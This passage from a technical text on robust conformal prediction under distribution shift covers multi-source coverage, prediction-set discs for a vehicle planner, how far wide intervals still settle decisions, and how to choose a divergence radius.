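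*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also relies on unlabelled data. It tests the change of cameras both alone and combined with an artificial change in how common each animal is. The combined test matters for reweighting by inputs, because changing how common each animal is can also change which label is most likely for a blurred image.

### Coverage for a list of distributions

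A company with labelled data from several hospitals may not know which one the next patient will come from. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, require the target coverage at each of these hospitals rather than over a divergence ball.

Their basic method has three steps.

1. For each source, compare the candidate label's score with that source's calibration scores. The p-value is the share of examples that fit at least as badly, with the new case counted among them.
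2. Take the largest of the label's p-values across the sources.
3. Include the label if this maximum is at least α.

The result is the union of the standard sets for the individual sources. Each source's set covers that source with probability 1 − α, so the union does too. Any mixture of the sources has the same guarantee, because its coverage is a weighted average of the sources' coverages.

The union can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the target coverage is 70% and a case could have label A, B or C. At one hospital the labels' probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and at another they are 50%, 20% and 30%. Adding the most probable labels until they reach the target gives {A, B} at the first hospital and {A, C} at the second, so the union contains all three labels. But {A, B} alone meets the target at both hospitals, covering 80% at the first and 70% at the second.

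Yang and Jin prove that the smallest set contains, for each input, the labels for which a weighted sum of the sources' label probabilities exceeds a threshold. The weights are positive for sources that are hard to cover for that input and zero for the others. Yang and Jin estimate the weights and probabilities from training data, use the sum as a common score for all sources, and form the union as before. If the estimates are poor, the sets become larger but keep their coverage.

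In simulations and on satellite images and medical service data, the learned score gave much smaller sets than the union of ordinary single-source sets. Some were about as small as a set for one source alone. Sets that small are not always possible, because if the likely outcomes at two hospitals barely overlap, every valid set has to include the likely outcomes at both.

The two clinics from the closure example show how this compares with a ball. Suppose the residuals are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 at the first clinic and 2 at the second, and the first clinic closes. The table gives the half-widths for a 90% coverage target and ample data. Each ball has the smallest radius that includes the shift caused by the closure. The last column gives the coverage at a third clinic, absent from the data, where the standard deviation is 3.

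| Method | Half-width | Coverage at the remaining clinic | Coverage at a third clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pooled data | 2.61 | 81% | 62% |
| List of two clinics | 3.29 | 90% | 73% |
| Bounded ratio, Γ = 2 | 3.30 | 90% | 73% |
| Chi-squared, 0.5 | 4.78 | 98% | 89% |
| KL, 0.693 | 7.92 | 99.99% | 99% |
| Total variation, 0.5 | infinite | 100% | 100% |

The list gives the narrowest valid interval for the closure but no guarantee for the third clinic, where its coverage falls to 73%. The KL ball includes this clinic, because the KL divergence of the clinic's scores from the pooled scores is about 0.46. The chi-squared divergence is infinite, so the 89% in that row comes from a wide interval, not from the theorem. A narrow description of the shift therefore gives smaller sets only by excluding cases like the third clinic.

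A user can combine the two ideas by calibrating every source at the inflated level β instead of 1 − α. The union of the resulting sets then has at least β coverage under every mixture of the sources, so with ample data it keeps 1 − α coverage within the chosen radius of any mixture. The radius only has to be as large as the distance between a new hospital and the nearest mixture of old ones.

A long list of sources also tends to make the union larger than necessary, because the union keeps the highest of several estimated thresholds. If ten sources were identical, with 100 calibration examples each and one common score, the union would cover about 94% on average when the target is 90%.

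### A vehicle that plans around its prediction sets

A planner can use a large set by choosing an action that is safe for every outcome in it, which a reader of a list of labels cannot do. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh, Hota and Lindemann test this in simulation. A vehicle has to travel along a two-lane corridor, with one obstacle coming towards it in its own lane and another moving in the same direction in the other lane.

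The score is the largest error in the predicted positions over all times, look-ahead steps and obstacles, after dividing each error by a typical size σ. The prediction set for an obstacle's position is then a disc around the predicted position, with radius

σ × (conformal threshold + robust correction).

At each step, the controller searches for the best plan that keeps a minimum distance from every disc. The robust correction enlarges the discs, which adds directly to the clearance. Any plan allowed with larger discs is also allowed with smaller ones, so a larger correction can only remove plans.

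Using one old dataset for all traffic conditions would require a large correction. To keep the correction small, the planner briefly observes the obstacles' average sideways speed, and the generative model produces prediction errors typical of that speed. In the tests, the generated errors were closest to the real ones when the model was given the true speed.

The experiment used ten environments in which the obstacles drifted progressively further sideways. Five supplied the training data for the generative model, and the other five were not in that data. The target coverage was 90%.

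| Calibration scores | Robust correction | Outcome when the vehicle plans only once |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed distribution | none | frequent safety violations |
| Generated for the observed speed | none | some safety violations |
| Generated for the observed speed | estimated from test data | near-perfect safety, target coverage reached |
| Generated for the observed speed | from a theoretical error bound | near-perfect safety, target coverage reached |

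When the vehicle replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even for planners whose coverage had fallen. Collisions happened only when an obstacle was well outside its disc, and replanning gives the vehicle a chance to react before it collides. With the robust corrections, safety was close to perfect even though the coverage target allowed one trajectory in ten to leave its discs. A user who needs 90% safety rather than 90% coverage might therefore be able to use smaller discs.

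The justification for the correction in the last row has a gap. The theoretical bound limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared movements, while the added margin is valid for the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits the largest movement. If 1% of the scores move by ten times r and the rest don't move, the 2-Wasserstein distance is only r. The good coverage in this row is therefore an experimental result and doesn't follow from the bound.

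The safety theorem assumes that the controller finds an allowed plan at every step. The paper reports safety and coverage, but not how often the vehicle reached its goal, how long it took or how often no plan existed. Those figures would show how much the larger discs hinder the vehicle. The paper describes the discs as not overly conservative, and an example drive in which the vehicle passes both obstacles supports this.

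The lane centres are one unit apart, so as a rough limit, the vehicle can't pass the oncoming obstacle from the centre of the other lane once the disc's radius plus the minimum distance exceeds one. A finite set can therefore be as useless to this planner as an infinite one, depending on the width of the road as well as the divergence.

### When a larger set still supports a decision

The number of labels in a set is a poor guide to its value unless one also knows what the labels would lead the user to do. A doctor knows which treatment to give when five possible infections all call for the same antibiotic, but not when there are two possible diagnoses and one requires surgery while the other rules it out.

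In regression, a decision often depends on whether the outcome lies above or below a limit, such as the load a bridge can carry. The interval settles the question if it lies entirely on one side of the limit. Suppose the predictions are normally distributed around the limit, with a standard deviation three times the scale of the noise. The next table gives the share of cases that the interval settles, based on the half-widths calculated earlier for a 90% target.

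| Noise | Ball | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | KL | 58% | 54% | 42% | 22% | 11% |
| Gaussian | Chi-squared | 58% | 54% | 46% | 38% | 34% |
| Student t, 3 d.f. | KL | 43% | 34% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Student t, 3 d.f. | Chi-squared | 43% | 34% | 18% | 4% | 1% |

With Gaussian noise and a KL radius of 0.5, the robust intervals are 2.2 times as wide as the standard ones but still determine the decision in more than a third as many cases. With Student t noise, the intervals at this radius are finite but determine the decision in almost no cases, so for a user who has to make it, they are effectively abstentions.

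Abstention can be valuable if an unsettled case can be handled another way, such as by sending a patient to a specialist or weighing a lorry. Its value depends on the cost and capacity of that alternative. If a specialist can see only a quarter of the patients, a method that leaves three quarters unsettled is impractical for the clinic, even if its guarantee is valid.

The guarantee also becomes weaker for the cases that the interval still settles. It limits misses to 10% of all cases, but after a shift every miss could be a settled case. If the interval still settles 22% of cases after the shift, the guarantee allows up to 45% of those to be misses. Before the shift, the same interval misses only 0.026% of all cases, so at most about one settled case in 850 is a miss. A user who acts only on settled cases would need a guarantee for those cases specifically.

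A useful baseline in classification is a blind rule that returns the full set of labels with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. It needs no model or data and has 90% coverage under every possible shift. With ten classes, its sets contain nine labels on average.

In the ten-class example, the weak model's robust set also has nine labels at a KL radius of 0.1, though it does exclude the least likely label for each input. At a radius of 0.5 it has all ten, more than the blind rule needs for the same target. An average set size close to 1 − α times the number of classes is therefore a sign that the sets give the user almost no information.

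### Two readings of a trivial set

One can defend returning a trivial set, because the user asked for 90% coverage under every distribution in the ball and no smaller set of this form guarantees it. The main alternative, a plug-in threshold at the largest calibration score, gives a finite interval but loses the guarantee without warning. A doctor who receives all ten possible diagnoses at least knows not to rely on the model, but may not realize that a set of three lacks the promised coverage.

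The opposing argument is that the user never needed protection from most of the shifts in the ball. When one of two clinics closes, calibrating at 95% is enough, yet the total variation ball that contains the closure gives a trivial set. With a better description of the shift, the same data and model give a useful guarantee. *When Environments Shift* takes this view. It notes that a large correction makes the controller too conservative, and it improves the calibration data until a small correction is enough.

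The least favourable distribution determines which argument applies, and for an f-divergence the user can inspect it. In the KL ball for the clinic closure, this distribution raises the probability of an event from 1 in 26,400 to 1 in 10. If a new scanner could plausibly cause such a change, the very wide set is a correct warning. If the only expected change is a different mix of known patients, the ball is too broad, and a list of clinics or a bounded ratio is a better model.

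Sometimes the set is trivial because the calibration sample is too small for an otherwise reasonable ball, which is a reason to label more examples.

### Showing the whole curve

Since the right radius is usually unknown, Ai and Ren propose computing the sets for several radii and letting the user choose. The user can then see how quickly the sets grow and decide how large a set to accept for more protection. Aolaritei and colleagues' maps of coverage and size for iWildCam are a version of this with two radii.

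For f-divergences and the bounded ratio, a single curve of set size against the level β is enough, with the radii as extra scales. The scales and sizes below are for a 90% target and ample calibration data.

| Level β | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation | Bounded ratio Γ | Gaussian half-width | Labels, accurate model | Labels, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.64 | 1 | 6 |
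| 95% | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 2 | 1.96 | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 0.144 | 0.409 | 0.090 | 10 | 2.58 | 4 | 9 |
| 99.5% | 0.209 | 0.907 | 0.095 | 20 | 2.81 | 5 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 0.367 | 4.91 | 0.099 | 100 | 3.29 | 8 | 10 |

The bounded-ratio column is probably the easiest to explain to someone outside statistics. It gives the factor by which misses may become more common before coverage drops below 90%. With the accurate model, sets of two labels allow for a doubling of misses, and sets of four allow for a tenfold increase. With the weak model, even the first step requires sets of seven of the ten labels, and a better model would help more than a different radius.

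The user should choose one radius for all cases rather than a new one for each. Suppose someone picks the largest radius that gives a set of at most two labels, and these sets contain the true label in 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If half of the cases are hard, coverage is 79% even without shift, because hard cases need larger sets and this rule excludes them.

Even a single choice can be slightly too optimistic if the curve and the final threshold come from the same calibration data. Using half the data to draw the curve and the other half to calibrate avoids this. With 1,000 examples, the split lowers the largest KL radius that gives a finite set from 0.37 to 0.30.
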